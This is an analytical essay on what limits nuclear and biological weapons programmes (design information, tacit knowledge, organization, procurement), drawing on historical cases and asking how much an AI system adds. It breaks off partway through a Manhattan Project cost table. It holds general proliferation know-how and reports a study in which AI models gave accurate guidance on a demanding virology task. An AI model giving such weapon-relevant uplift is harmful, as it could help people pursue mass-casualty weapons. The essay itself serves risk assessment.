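# Organizational know-how and procurement as the bottleneck in weapons and industrial programmes

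## What a weapons programme needs and what counts as its bottleneck

A weapons programme is an effort, usually by a state, to design a weapon, produce it and get it working. Historians, political scientists and intelligence analysts have compared such programmes for decades, especially nuclear ones, because some succeeded within a few years while others failed after decades of work.

Scientific knowledge often doesn't explain why some programmes succeed and others fail. A programme can have the science, the money and even the machines and still produce nothing. Libya bought nuclear equipment that probably nobody in the country could have used. Similarly, in civil industry, an American company gave up the country's own project to enrich uranium with lasers in 1999, after 27 years and more than $2 billion, as Acton recounts in *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*. The question of what such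 efforts lack now also interests people who want to know how much an AI system with expert technical knowledge would help.

### The inputs

In *The Less Apparent Component* (2013), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Michael Dennis gives what he calls an incomplete list of the requirements for a nuclear weapon. It includes enriched uranium or plutonium, physicists and chemists, computing power, processing plants, money, a test site, and institutions that can build and manage a large construction project. Broader categories make programmes easier to compare.

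Design information is knowledge of a weapon's or machine's working principles and layout, as distinct from knowledge of how to manufacture it. It is explicit knowledge, which people can write down in words, formulas or drawings and pass on without meeting. For example, an architect's drawings show where the walls of a house stand but not how to lay the bricks.

The bricklayer's skill is tacit knowledge, meaning skill and judgement that a person or team gains by practice and cannot get from documents. Dennis's example is the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator. Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley published many papers on it, yet physicists elsewhere often could not build one without the help of a Lawrence student, and Merle Tuve in Washington hired a Berkeley graduate to be sure of success. This kind of skill can also be built into equipment. When biologists first used the polymerase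 chain reaction, a technique for copying DNA, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands". Now laboratories buy a machine and train people to run it. A later generation may therefore be able to buy equipment that replaces a skill whose scarcity delayed an earlier one.

Organizational know-how is the ability to divide work, choose contractors, schedule, correct errors and make the parts work together. The main contractor on a hospital project supplies this ability, and may do none of the building work itself. The US Army looked for the same ability when it chose Leslie Groves, who had overseen the Pentagon's construction, to run the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War.

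Materials and equipment are the most obvious inputs, but a programme can own them and still lack absorptive capacity, the ability to put acquired equipment or information to work. The political scientist Alexander Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, breaks this capacity down into finance, capital, organizational maturity and an ability to focus and experiment. He also points out that a machine depends on its surroundings. A design that requires precision workshops and a supply of engineers may slow down a country that has neither.

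A programme obtains what it cannot make through a procurement network of suppliers, intermediaries, workshops and shippers. A car factory has one too, and its assembly line stops if the windscreens don't arrive, however much money the firm has. Procurement is a separate item on the list because a buyer with cash may still find no willing seller.

The remaining input is an exemplar, a complete working specimen that engineers can copy. A manufacturer who buys a rival's vacuum cleaner and takes it apart has one. An exemplar proves that the design works, and engineers can measure details that the drawings leave out. It shows much less about how the rival made the parts.

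The critical material in a nuclear programme is fissile material, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation defines as material that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Weapons use plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Both elements also have civil uses in power generation and medicine, which makes them dual-use items. Natural uranium contains only 0.7% of the useful isotope, uranium-235, and the rest is chemically identical to it, so separating the two is extremely laborious. Toby Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, puts the cost of separation at about 60% of the Manhattan Project's budget. Using plutonium avoids this work but requires a reactor and a plant to process the spent fuel. The gas centrifuge, now the main means of enrichment, spins uranium in gaseous form at high speed to separate the slightly heavier isotope from the lighter one.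 Each pass changes the mixture only a little, so a plant needs many fast and precise machines, and governments restrict the trade in their parts. How hard centrifuges are to obtain is disputed. R. Scott Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that nearly all states could build the basic 1960s model without foreign help.

### Finding the bottleneck

All of these inputs matter to some degree, so listing them doesn't identify the bottleneck. A programme's bottleneck is the input whose improvement alone would most have changed the programme's outcome or duration. Finding it means estimating what would have changed if each input in turn had been supplied while the others stayed fixed.

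Nobody can rerun history to carry out the test, but occasionally a programme receives an input from outside, which comes close. According to press reports that Dennis cites, China gave Pakistan blueprints for a bomb in 1982, along with enough highly enriched uranium for two. Dennis judges that the gift had minimal effect on the speed of Pakistan's programme, because the Pakistanis still had to learn how to build the weapon. If he is right, a lack of blueprints was not the bottleneck. This inference is uncertain because it rests on news reports and on a guess about how fast Pakistan would have moved without the gift.

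The test can also miss a bottleneck when a programme lacks more than one input. If a programme has neither a supplier nor anybody able to run the machines, providing only one of them changes nothing, so neither passes as the bottleneck even though the programme needs both. The inputs then have to be tested in pairs or larger groups. For the same reason, a bottleneck is specific to a particular programme at a particular time. For example, a set of drawings that is useless to one team may be the last thing another team is missing.

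Spending is a poor substitute for the test because budgets hardly record the sudden progress that a few very talented people can make. Ord calls this "insight" and distinguishes it from "grind", the steady progress that money and large numbers of workers can buy, which budgets record fairly well. By his figures, all the scientific work on the Manhattan Project came to only 8% of its cost, but he warns that this share understates the difficulty, since no country could have found many more elite scientists during the war at any price.

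Lacking some inputs stops a programme, while lacking others only delays it. A programme cannot build a nuclear weapon without fissile material, whatever else it has. Dennis calls the lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower" rather than a show stopper. He argues that a programme without it will fail more often in its early stages, spend more on trial and error and take longer, but can build up the skill as it goes, as the Americans did the first time.

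He makes this claim only about tacit knowledge, and it may not extend to organization. Kemp and his colleagues studied the history of 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. Kemp told MIT News in *3 Questions* that the technological barrier had faded in the 1970s and 1980s, and that the remaining difficulty was knowing how to run a research and development programme. In his view, political, bureaucratic and cultural institutions seem to have held back Libya and possibly Iraq. These one or two cases out of 21 show that weak organization can halt a programme, but they are little evidence of how often it does.

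A delayed programme can also fail because it runs out of time. According to Ord, German reactor researchers came very close to a self-sustaining chain reaction in early 1945, a few weeks before Allied troops overran them. In peacetime, a programme may run out of time when a new government takes office or a foreign intelligence service finds the site. Dennis values delay because it gives diplomacy and economic pressure time to work.

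### When improvements multiply and when they do not

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a programme has 20 necessary stages, each with an independent 90% chance of success. The chance that the whole programme succeeds is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Making one stage perfect raises this to 13.5%. Raising ten stages to 99% gives 0.9¹⁰ × 0.99¹⁰, or about 32%, and raising all twenty to 99% gives about 82%.

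Michael Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993) builds an economic theory on this kind of multiplication. The title refers to the seals whose malfunction destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*, one component among thousands. In Kremer's model, output is proportional to q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ, where each q is the share of its full value that a product keeps, on average, after one worker performs one task. Within a production process, several less skilled workers cannot replace one skilled worker, just as two mediocre chefs cannot replace a good one.

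Kremer assumes that different workers' mistakes are independent, but in a weapons programme they often will not be. A director's skill in choosing contractors affects the odds of success at many stages at once. This is some reason to expect better organization to help more than a better drawing, though how much more depends on how many stages the drawing affects.

The example also leaves out second attempts. If a team notices that a stage has failed and can try again at the same odds, the stage fails only when both attempts fail, which happens once in a hundred times. Allowing one retry at every stage therefore raises the whole programme's chance of success from 12% to 82% without any improvement in skill, though the retries use time and materials. This is a large part of why missing skill tends to slow a programme rather than stop it, provided that somebody can tell what went wrong and has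 the authority to order another try.

Time follows a different rule. If, again with an invented figure, design takes 15% of a programme's duration and each stage starts only when the previous one ends, even instant, perfect design would shorten the programme by only 15%, for example from ten years to eight and a half. If crews build the production plant during the design work and take longer than the designers, instant design may save no time.

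Sometimes a programme's weakest stage limits its output, and sometimes its output depends on many factors multiplied together. The weakest stage sets the limit when the stages produce quantities that have to match. A state with material for one bomb can build only one, even if it has parts for fifty more. *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, a preliminary paper on economic growth by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026), states more generally that when tasks cannot easily replace one another, infinite output in all but one of them still leaves total output no larger than that of the remaining task.

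Where the stages carry separate risks of failure, their chances of success multiply, so improving one stage helps more the better the others already are. In the 20-stage example, raising one stage from 90% to 99% adds about 1.2 percentage points to the chance of overall success if the other nineteen stand at 90%, and about 7.4 points if they stand at 99%. The same technical help is therefore worth about six times as much to the more competent programme. In *O-Ring Automation*, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb make the related point that when the qualities of tasks multiply, automating one task changes the return to automating the others, so one cannot judge each task in isolation.

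Alternative routes complicate both pictures. Ord diagrams the requirements for an atomic bomb, separating steps that are all necessary from those that can substitute for each other. A bomb needs either uranium-235 or plutonium, and the United States pursued both at once, finishing the first weapon of each type within three days of each other. If two independent routes each have a 50% chance of success, there is a 75% chance that at least one succeeds. An obstacle on one route is therefore a bottleneck only if the alternative is unavailable or costs more than the programme can afford.

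### The question about AI

AI systems can already supply explicit technical knowledge, but it is unclear how much difference this makes to people who lack the other inputs. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much more people achieve with an AI system than with the other resources available to them. An AI agent, a system that pursues a task over many steps by using software tools with limited human direction, might also take over some of the scheduling and purchasing. Developers can also deliberately limit an AI to certain subjects, such as physics or engineering, and keep it from knowledge of people and institutions. If organization is the usual bottleneck, such a domain-restricted AI should give an incompetent programme little, though a well-run programme missing one technical answer might still gain a good deal. Montgomery expects AI to have little net effect on the spread of nuclear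 weapons, but he argues mainly from the record of earlier technologies, not from trials of AI systems. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, adds that the weak links that slow down builders may help attackers, since someone attacking a financial system has to break only one of them.

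## What design information alone has achieved

The closest historical comparisons to an AI system that only answers technical questions are groups that had, or could work out, good design information but had little else.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In the early 1960s, American analysts wrote of the "Nth country problem", the prospect that an unknown number of additional countries would acquire nuclear weapons. Four countries already had them, and President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 or 20 might have them by the 1970s. In spring 1964, the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began an experiment to test whether a few capable physicists could design a credible bomb from published sources alone. The bomb needed a "militarily significant" yield, which the laboratory defined only as enough for a small number of bombs to noticeably affect a small nation's foreign relations. The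 National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, gives the fullest account of what followed.

The laboratory started with two recent PhDs, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined them in spring 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966 for a regular job at Livermore. Their research had been on the decay and magnetism of atomic nuclei, on solids and on liquid helium. According to *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969), they had no training in the specialized physics of bomb design and little knowledge of reactors. But when asked whether any three physicists could have done the work, James Frank, the veteran weapons designer who edited the project's reports, suggested not. The laboratory hired selectively, and he placed all three in the top quarter of American physics PhDs.

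The three physicists could read anything unclassified. They could also ask Livermore's staff to run calculations and experiments that used only published information and techniques. All requests and replies had to be in writing, because a weapons designer's reaction in person might have revealed that they were on the right track. According to Frank, the staff answered only what they were asked and didn't mention when the physicists were heading in the wrong direction. Even so, the physicists had a first-rate laboratory doing their computing, which a small state would have had to arrange for itself.

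The physicists chose to design a plutonium weapon, although they believed they could have finished a uranium one much sooner. They thought plutonium had more potential for later development and found the problem more appealing because it was more challenging. F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, who reviewed the design for the laboratory, remarked that a government might care more about quick results than about an appealing problem. A real programme would have needed somebody with the authority to choose between the two designs.

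The physicists handed in their final design in December 1966. The project had taken about three person-years, almost half of it spent on the final report and other paperwork. In April 1967 the laboratory told them to assume the device had been exploded and gave them a result. The committee overseeing the experiment then held a small party with a cake that read "Welcome to the Club".

Whether the bomb would have worked is less certain than most retellings suggest. Frank told officials in Washington that the experiment had succeeded, and a State Department official who heard the briefing called the design workable. Decades later, Dobson recalled Frank telling him that the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. Dobson's memory may not be exact, because he remembered hearing this only after the last briefing, in 1968, but according to the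 1969 report he had received test results in April 1967.

The historian Alex Wellerstein (2012) is sceptical. His *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* points to the few passages of Eby and Germain's review that the censors left in. The laboratory's calculations, which used computer programs that the physicists never had, disagreed with some of the physicists' figures, and the reviewers thought confidence in the predicted yield was unwarranted. Wellerstein suspects that the bomb would have produced a few kilotons at most, while he takes "militarily significant" to mean a dozen or so. He wrote before the release of the 1969 report, in which Frank plainly calls the outcome a success. That report makes it more likely that the laboratory thought well of the design, but its reasons are still secret.

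Nobody made any plutonium, machined a part or assembled a device. The laboratory deliberately set aside the production of nuclear material, which Frank called the first major technical problem, and also ruled out engineering and fabrication. One appendix estimates that a plant to produce the plutonium would have cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, with a staff of several hundred. Each year of operation would have taken at least a hundred times as much labour as the whole design.

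Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) describes an experiment in which three able newcomers, with an excellent laboratory to do their calculations, reached a paper design that professionals took seriously. The article concludes that the trio showed fissile material, not scientific know-how, to be the limiting factor. That may be true, but the experiment could not show it because it left out materials and manufacture. It is evidence about how hard design information is to obtain, but hardly any about what a group can do with that information.

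### Livermore's first two tests

Livermore's own designers began with far better information, but their first two devices failed. The United States set up the laboratory in 1952 as a second weapons laboratory alongside Los Alamos, which had designed the wartime bombs. According to Dennis, the new staff had access to all of Los Alamos's explicit knowledge. They exploded their first device, Ruth, on 31 March 1953, six months after the laboratory opened, and their second, Ray, on 11 April. Both fizzled, releasing far less energy than planned. More than half of Ruth's steel tower was left standing. Supporters of the laboratory had argued that the country needed new ideas in weapons design. After the second failure, the director of Los Alamos, Norris Bradbury, asked "Where are the new ideas?", according to Physics and History's *Koon* (2020), a blog post on Livermore's early years.

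Dennis attributes the failures to missing tacit knowledge, because the designers were well trained and had the documents but had never built a nuclear weapon. In its own history, the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory describes Ruth as a test of a new kind of design, meant to lead to smaller and more efficient bombs. On that account, the tests failed because the designs were ambitious, and experienced people might have failed too. The laboratory has an interest in describing its failures as boldness, but Dennis also concedes that the designers wanted weapons completely different from those of Los Alamos and used unfamiliar materials and techniques.

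Separating the two explanations would require knowing whether the newcomers could have built an existing Los Alamos design, or whether Los Alamos veterans would have failed with Livermore's. Neither account includes such a comparison. The explanations also overlap, because the further a new design departs from the documented ones, the more the designer has to rely on judgement instead of documents. The fizzles are therefore weak evidence that Livermore could not have copied a Los Alamos bomb.

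Professionals with full access to secret information were confident enough in their calculations to put two devices on towers, and they were wrong both times. The Nth Country design was checked only by calculation. In its favour, Wellerstein thinks the three physicists were more or less trying to reproduce a bomb that had worked in 1945, and it is safer to predict that such a copy will work than that a new design will. The physicists themselves considered their design credible without a test, but saw no way to design a credible thermonuclear weapon, the more powerful type that uses fusion, without testing.

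Livermore recovered quickly, and in 1956 it exploded one of its largest designs, a five-megaton device, near Bikini Atoll. It was able to recover because the government was willing to pay for more tests and other people produced its fissile material. The same two failures would have set back a small state much further if it had only enough material for one or two bombs.

### The Chinese design in Pakistan

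Pakistan reportedly received uranium as well as a design from China, which makes Dennis's judgement that the gift did little to speed up its bomb more surprising. The evidence for the gift is fairly good, though most of the details come from Abdul Qadeer Khan, a leading figure in Pakistan's nuclear programme. Smith and Warrick obtained written accounts by Khan through a former journalist and drew on them in *Pakistan's Khan confirms China's help with nukes*, a 2009 *Washington Post* report. Khan wrote that a Pakistani military aircraft left the Chinese city of Urumqi in 1982 with the uranium in five steel boxes, and that a blueprint for a simple weapon came with it. China had already tested the weapon.

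Khan was in disgrace and under house arrest, so he may have wanted to show that governments had approved what he did. American officials gave his story some support, saying that they had known of the transfer for decades and had once confronted the Chinese about it in private. Chinese officials have always denied helping any country to get the bomb. The documents from the time are less definite. Unredacted's *The China-Pakistan Nuclear Connection Revealed* (2009) quotes a 1983 report in which the State Department said it believed that the two countries had cooperated on fissile material and "possibly also nuclear weapon design". When the National Security Archive (2004) reviewed the public record, the United States had declassified no intelligence reports on the subject.

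There is much less evidence about speed. Dennis cites Smith and Warrick's article as a source on the gift, but they wrote that it "significantly speeded" Pakistan's effort, which contradicts his view. He offers no evidence of his own about the programme's pace.

American estimates allow a rough check. According to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*, State Department intelligence thought by early summer 1981 that Pakistan was "probably capable of producing a workable device", but did not expect its enrichment plant to yield enough material for a test before 1983. *Pakistan-China*, a Defense Intelligence Agency cable from December 1985, concerns reports that Pakistan had acquired a weapon that October. If these reports and Khan's date are both right, about three years passed between the gift and the first weapon. That is a long time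 for a country that held a tested design and enough uranium for two bombs, and it is the best support for Dennis's view.

Other explanations fit the dates about as well. If the 1981 estimate was correct, Pakistan's designers already had a workable design and the Chinese one may largely have duplicated it, so the gift is little evidence of what a design is worth to a team without one. Pakistan may also not have been free to use the uranium. *Chinese aid to Pakistan's nuclear weapons program* (2017), a post on a personal blog that quotes a book, dates the gift to 1981 and reports Khan as saying that the uranium stayed in storage until 1985, when Pakistan offered to return it and China replied that the loan was now a gift. This is a weak source for such an important claim. If the claim is true, the delay may reflect the terms of the loan or a political decision rather than a lack of skill.

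### What a known design is worth

All of this suggests that design information is obtainable but not enough. It still has some value, and American officials have treated it that way. The U.S. Department of State's *Pakistan's Response to the Indian Nuclear Explosion* (1974) estimated that Pakistan could have plutonium ready for a device by 1977 and, with foreign help in building the device, could test one shortly afterwards. Without foreign bomb technology, it would probably need several years longer. This was a forecast, and "help in building" may mean experienced people as well as drawings.

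The Department of Energy still censors the Nth Country reports heavily. At the briefings, someone asked the physicists what they would now tell their spies to steal, and the censors have removed the answer. The National Security Archive is appealing against some of the deletions, but finds it hard to fault the judgement that design information deserves special protection.

A known design is valuable partly because it removes doubt. Dobson said that the big advantage he and his colleagues had over the wartime physicists was that "we knew it could work". A scientist who approaches a government today doesn't have to argue that a bomb is possible, but doubt on that point delayed the start of the American atomic bomb project. By Dennis's account, news of fission reached American physicists at the end of 1938, but they could not interest the armed services in a weapon, and the government's first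 uranium committee accomplished little. Vannevar Bush, who took charge of defence research in 1940, commissioned three successive studies from the National Academy of Sciences before he asked President Roosevelt for a full-scale effort. Roosevelt gave his initial approval in October 1941, nearly three years after the news arrived. The country was not yet at war, so doubt about the physics was probably only part of the reason for the delay.

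A later team that knows which design worked can also skip approaches that failed. Los Alamos first planned to build its plutonium bomb on the same principle as its uranium bomb, found that this could not work, and turned its full resources to another method. Its staff were not sure the new method would succeed until they tested it in July 1945.

However, no one can now provide much of this benefit, because every government has known since August 1945 that an atomic bomb is possible. That knowledge therefore cannot explain why some later programmes did better than others. The Nth Country Experiment suggests that a finished design would now save a team of similar ability about three person-years of work, including reports. A design that another country has tested should be worth more, because the buyer also avoids some of the failures that Livermore went through.

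Frank granted that a stolen set of official blueprints might convey some basic facts to a buyer, but he thought most technical people would consider the transfer of "knowledge and understanding" much more difficult. Soviet engineers had plans from the spy Klaus Fuchs and still needed about four years to build an industry and a bomb, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project had taken.

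## Tacit knowledge: skill that documents do not carry

Frank's doubt that stolen blueprints would convey "knowledge and understanding" resembles an idea that the chemist Michael Polanyi put forward in the mid-twentieth century. Polanyi observed that "we can know more than we can tell". People who can ride a bicycle, for example, find it hard to explain how they do it.

Polanyi had political reasons for stressing this. According to Dennis, he feared that governments were taking control of science, above all in Nazi Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union, and he opposed people in Britain who wanted the state to plan research. He reasoned that if scientific skill is personal, the state can never possess it, and only people who have done research are fit to manage it. The Manhattan Project is an awkward case for this argument, since an army officer ran it and the government could use physicists' skill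 by hiring them.

### Copying a laser

Polanyi's observation about skill doesn't depend on his politics, and sociologists later checked it by watching scientists at work. In 1970 Harry Collins, then a master's student at the University of Essex, looked for a thesis topic in the university's laboratories. According to Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), he wrote about a group trying to copy a new type of laser. He followed this up in *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), which is named after the laser.

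The laboratories in the study were reputable, but some failed to build a working laser. Every scientist who succeeded had got some of the necessary knowledge by talking to other people, not just from written sources. Nobody succeeded when the informant was a middleman who had not built the laser himself.

The finding about middlemen is stronger evidence than the finding about documents, because those scientists could ask questions and still failed, so conversation alone was not enough. Few scientists may have seriously tried to manage with the papers alone, since anyone who wants a working laser will naturally call somebody who has one. Authors also leave things out of papers for ordinary reasons, such as lack of space, rivalry or not realizing that a detail matters.

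A later dispute raises the same difficulty. Physicists in Moscow reported that vibrations in sapphire died away very slowly, which made the crystal a candidate for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors. Laboratories in the United States and Britain failed to reproduce the measurement for about two decades, and some of the scientists came to distrust each other. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, explains the case partly by tacit knowledge and stresses the importance of personal contact. But he also suggests that a small addition to experimental reports would help other laboratories repeat results, so he thinks scientists could have written down some of the missing knowledge. A 2014 Nature editorial on the affair, *A little knowledge*, calls the significance of tacit knowledge "moot".

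The term "tacit knowledge" covers both knowledge that people could write down but haven't and knowledge that they can't write down. A team that has only the documents lacks both kinds, but the first stops being a barrier once somebody records it.

### Could nuclear weapons be uninvented?

People often say that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented, since the physics will always be in the textbooks. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, of the University of Edinburgh, disagreed. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that in a qualified sense the world could lose the ability to make them. Their argument has roughly these steps:

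Premise 1: Designing and building nuclear weapons takes tacit knowledge as well as explicit knowledge.

Premise 2: People acquire tacit knowledge only by working for a long time with someone who has it or by recreating it themselves.

Premise 3: If the people with a skill stop practising it and train no successors, the skill dies with them.

Premise 4: Creating a lost skill again is not necessarily any easier than creating it the first time.

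If everyone stopped designing and making nuclear weapons for long enough, perhaps two generations, anyone who wanted them again would have to reinvent them, even with the old drawings and some surviving weapons.

The second and third premises nearly follow from the meaning of the term. The first is a historical claim, and most of the evidence concerns it.

Some of that evidence comes from the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. MacKenzie recounts in *Knowing Machines* that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised his friend Edward Teller not to join, because he thought the bomb would be easy to put together once the plutonium was available. Robert Oppenheimer, the future director, thought that three experienced people and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. By 1945 the technical staff numbered about 3,000. The physicists had underestimated the work, but this doesn't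 show that the missing knowledge was tacit. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that the laboratory might have needed only explicit knowledge from metallurgy and engineering.

Their interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff of American weapons laboratories are more direct evidence. By then the designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, running on some of the world's fastest machines, but they insisted that the programs were approximations and that somebody had to judge when to trust them. A newcomer with a good background in physics took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One interviewee had tried and failed to put everything into a classified textbook. In the late 1980s the United States had about fifty good designers by one estimate and about seventy by another.

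The factories depended on designers' judgement too. Parts inevitably picked up small nicks and scratches, and discarding or fully testing every damaged part would have cost too much. The plants sent reports of the damage to the laboratories, where designers decided whether it mattered. Livermore's designers handled 150 to 200 such reports a month for each weapon system.

Designers had a motive to stress their own judgement, because many opposed a ban on nuclear tests, and a ban looks more dangerous if the computer programs are worthless without people trained through testing. MacKenzie answers that the minority who favoured a ban also accepted the role of tacit knowledge, as did the computer specialists, whom one might expect to defend the programs. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*, senior managers at both laboratories hold that the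 arsenal's reliability ultimately depends on expert judgement, but Ray Kidder of Livermore and Richard Garwin, a physicist who has long advised the weapons programmes, dispute this.

The interviewees had also spent their careers on sophisticated weapons, whose performance is more sensitive to small changes than that of simple designs. The interviews are therefore better evidence about what it takes to maintain an American arsenal than about what a country needs to build its first bomb.

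The best evidence on first bombs comes from other countries' attempts to copy one. The Soviet team had Fuchs's description but nobody who had worked on the American project. Its leader, Yuli Khariton, asked for seventy people for the new design centre. Officials questioned the number, but he eventually needed several times as many. He later said his staff had to repeat all the American calculations and experiments. The scientists had little experience of production, and in 1948 the programme brought in a senior mechanical engineer to run that side of the work.

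Britain, unlike the Soviet Union, had scientists who had been at Los Alamos, but it still took longer than the Manhattan Project to build a bomb. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article by Mackenzie and Spinardi, adds that the British bomb differed significantly from the one Britain set out to copy. The time Britain and the Soviet Union took cannot show how hard the design work was, because both were also building an industry to make the fissile material, and their resources and urgency differed.

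Livermore's first two tests failed, but the first tests of all the other countries seem to have succeeded, mostly without much personal contact with an earlier team. This counts against the argument, because if tacit knowledge were very hard to recreate, some of those countries should have failed at first. The record fits a weaker claim, that each country had to develop the skill for itself and could do so within several years.

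MacKenzie and Spinardi add other qualifications to their conclusion. Knowing that a bomb is possible would encourage anyone trying to reinvent it. Some of the relevant skills also exist in civil nuclear power and conventional weapons work, so they would survive the end of nuclear weapons. A group that wanted only a crude weapon might avoid much of the large programmes' work. Even for advanced weapons, the need for tacit knowledge may vary. Three of the four countries that followed the United States from the atomic to the hydrogen bomb made the step faster than the Americans had, which suggests the step depended less on tacit knowledge.

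With these limits, "uninvention" means that rearming would be slow, which could still matter because other governments would have more time to notice. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) builds on this idea and treats the loss of tacit knowledge as one part of "unmaking" a weapons complex, along with dismantling its institutions and its networks of materials.

### Losing skill by accident

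A country can also lose skill unintentionally. The United States stopped nuclear testing for three years from 1958. Designers who remembered the period told MacKenzie and Spinardi that people came to rely more on their computer programs, especially after some senior staff left. When testing resumed, one test showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated how ageing affected some of their weapons. The designers' skill had depended on regularly discovering their mistakes, and without tests they had very few ways to do so.

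Fogbank is a more familiar example. The United States struggled to make this nuclear warhead material again after production had stopped. The case shows that a rich state can lose the ability to make something it once made routinely, even with its weapons laboratories still open. It is good evidence for tacit knowledge in particular only if the original records were complete, because otherwise missing records could explain the trouble just as well as missing skill.

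### Knowledge in people, teams and organizations

Britain made slow progress even though several of the right people had come home. This would make sense if some tacit knowledge belongs to groups rather than to individuals. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons programmes at George Mason University, distinguishes the tacit knowledge of a person, a team and an organization in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2026).

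Some personal knowledge is unconscious, so an experienced technician may do something essential without noticing. An apprentice who works alongside the technician can pick it up without either of them realizing it.

A team knows more than its members know separately. In a good restaurant kitchen, for example, the cooks know when to start each dish by watching each other. A cook who moves to another restaurant takes along a skill with sauces but not the timing. This shared knowledge tends to disappear when a team breaks up. The British scientists who left Los Alamos may have lost it in the same way, though shortages of money and industrial capacity could also explain the delay.

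Organizations hold tacit knowledge in their usual ways of working and reasoning about problems. The way managers divide the work can help people learn from each other or prevent them from doing so. In *Barriers to bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argued that secret programmes are at a particular disadvantage because secrecy restricts who may talk to whom. She found the same kinds of obstacle in large state programmes and in small programmes, including that of the Japanese group Aum Shinrikyo.

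Her clearest case is a Soviet plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, which had orders to produce an anthrax weapon that an institute in Russia had designed. The institute sent samples and extensive written protocols, but the plant's staff could not produce the weapon from these. A team from the institute had to come and work beside the staff to fill the gaps in their knowledge. Adapting the process to the plant, its people and its surroundings then took three more years of experiments. Success took five years in all, apparently including those three, and the resulting weapon differed from the original.

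The case comes close to the bottleneck test because the inputs arrived one after another. Documents and samples did not produce a result, so a lack of documents was not the bottleneck. The visiting team did help, which suggests that the plant had been short of tacit knowledge. But the team could not simply hand over the skill, since the staff still had years of work to do. It is less clear how much of the five years came from the special difficulty of the task, because moving a complicated process to a new factory is often slow and she doesn't compare Stepnogorsk with an ordinary Soviet plant.

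### Can the barrier be written down or built in?

Tacit knowledge becomes less of an obstacle when somebody builds it into a product, such as the machines that now copy DNA. Dennis points out that companies can even buy particle accelerators today.

Buying equipment helps less when many machines must work together. Iraq bought a lot of advanced equipment for its nuclear programme and had a large technically trained workforce, but it had not succeeded by 1991. MacKenzie blames a lack of skilled personnel for much of the slow progress. An Israeli air raid in 1981 also disabled a reactor that may have been the intended source of plutonium, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of skill.

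Revill and Jefferson argue that information and communications technology has also partly eroded some aspects of the tacit knowledge barrier in the life sciences. A video, for instance, can show how a technician holds an instrument, which a written protocol leaves out. But they still think tacit knowledge matters, and that people who ignore it misunderstand the difficulties of biological weapons programmes and misjudge the threat.

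Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue more directly, in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (RAND), that safety assessments put too much trust in tacit knowledge as a barrier. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who successfully carried out complex chemistry to build an explosive. From this and from past efforts to document laboratory work, they derive "elements of success" for technical projects, which they say a language model can describe in words. They then held dialogues with three AI models from 2024 about a demanding virology task and judged the guidance accurate. They conclude that such models can already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon.

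The Norwegian case shows that one determined person can sometimes acquire difficult practical skills, but we can't tell from one success how many others tried and failed. The dialogues are evidence that models can put into words much of what people have called tacit, but they don't show that a beginner could act on the advice, because they test only the advice itself.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answers this kind of argument without naming Brent and McKelvey. She replies that AI-generated protocols can contain critical errors, which novices lack the knowledge to recognize. Even perfect instructions are explicit knowledge, so they don't give the reader practical skill or the expertise to adapt a procedure to a different laboratory, as the staff at Stepnogorsk had to. She accepts that AI may help experts diagnose problems, but they would still have to test its suggestions by experiment.

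Her point about errors will matter less as models improve, since a user who rarely receives a wrong answer has less need to spot one. Her point about adaptation is harder to dismiss. An AI can suggest what to change when something goes wrong, but it relies on what the user notices and reports, and a beginner may not notice the important thing. Trials in which beginners do the work are needed to measure how often this makes them fail.

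She also objects that her opponents define tacit knowledge too narrowly, as tips that somebody could write down. This may be a fair criticism where a project needs a team, because even if an AI described each specialist's technique perfectly, the specialists would still have to learn how to work together. The criticism applies much less to the Norwegian example, because a person working alone has no team to build. If she is right, written advice from an AI should help most with small projects that one person can do, and least with the large programmes that produced nuclear weapons.

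## Organizational know-how: the Manhattan Project as an industrial enterprise

The Manhattan Project was the first of those large programmes and is the best documented, so it is a good case for studying what an organization adds to its members' skills. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that he deplored scientists' habit of pretending they had done the job with their own hands. Scientists had been necessary, he said, but "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb". *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein 2013) quotes this testimony and breaks down the project's cost.

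### Where the money and labour went

By the end of 1945 the project had cost about $1.89 billion, in the dollars of the time.

| Where the money went | Cost ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee (uranium enrichment, pilot reactor) | 1,188 | 63% |
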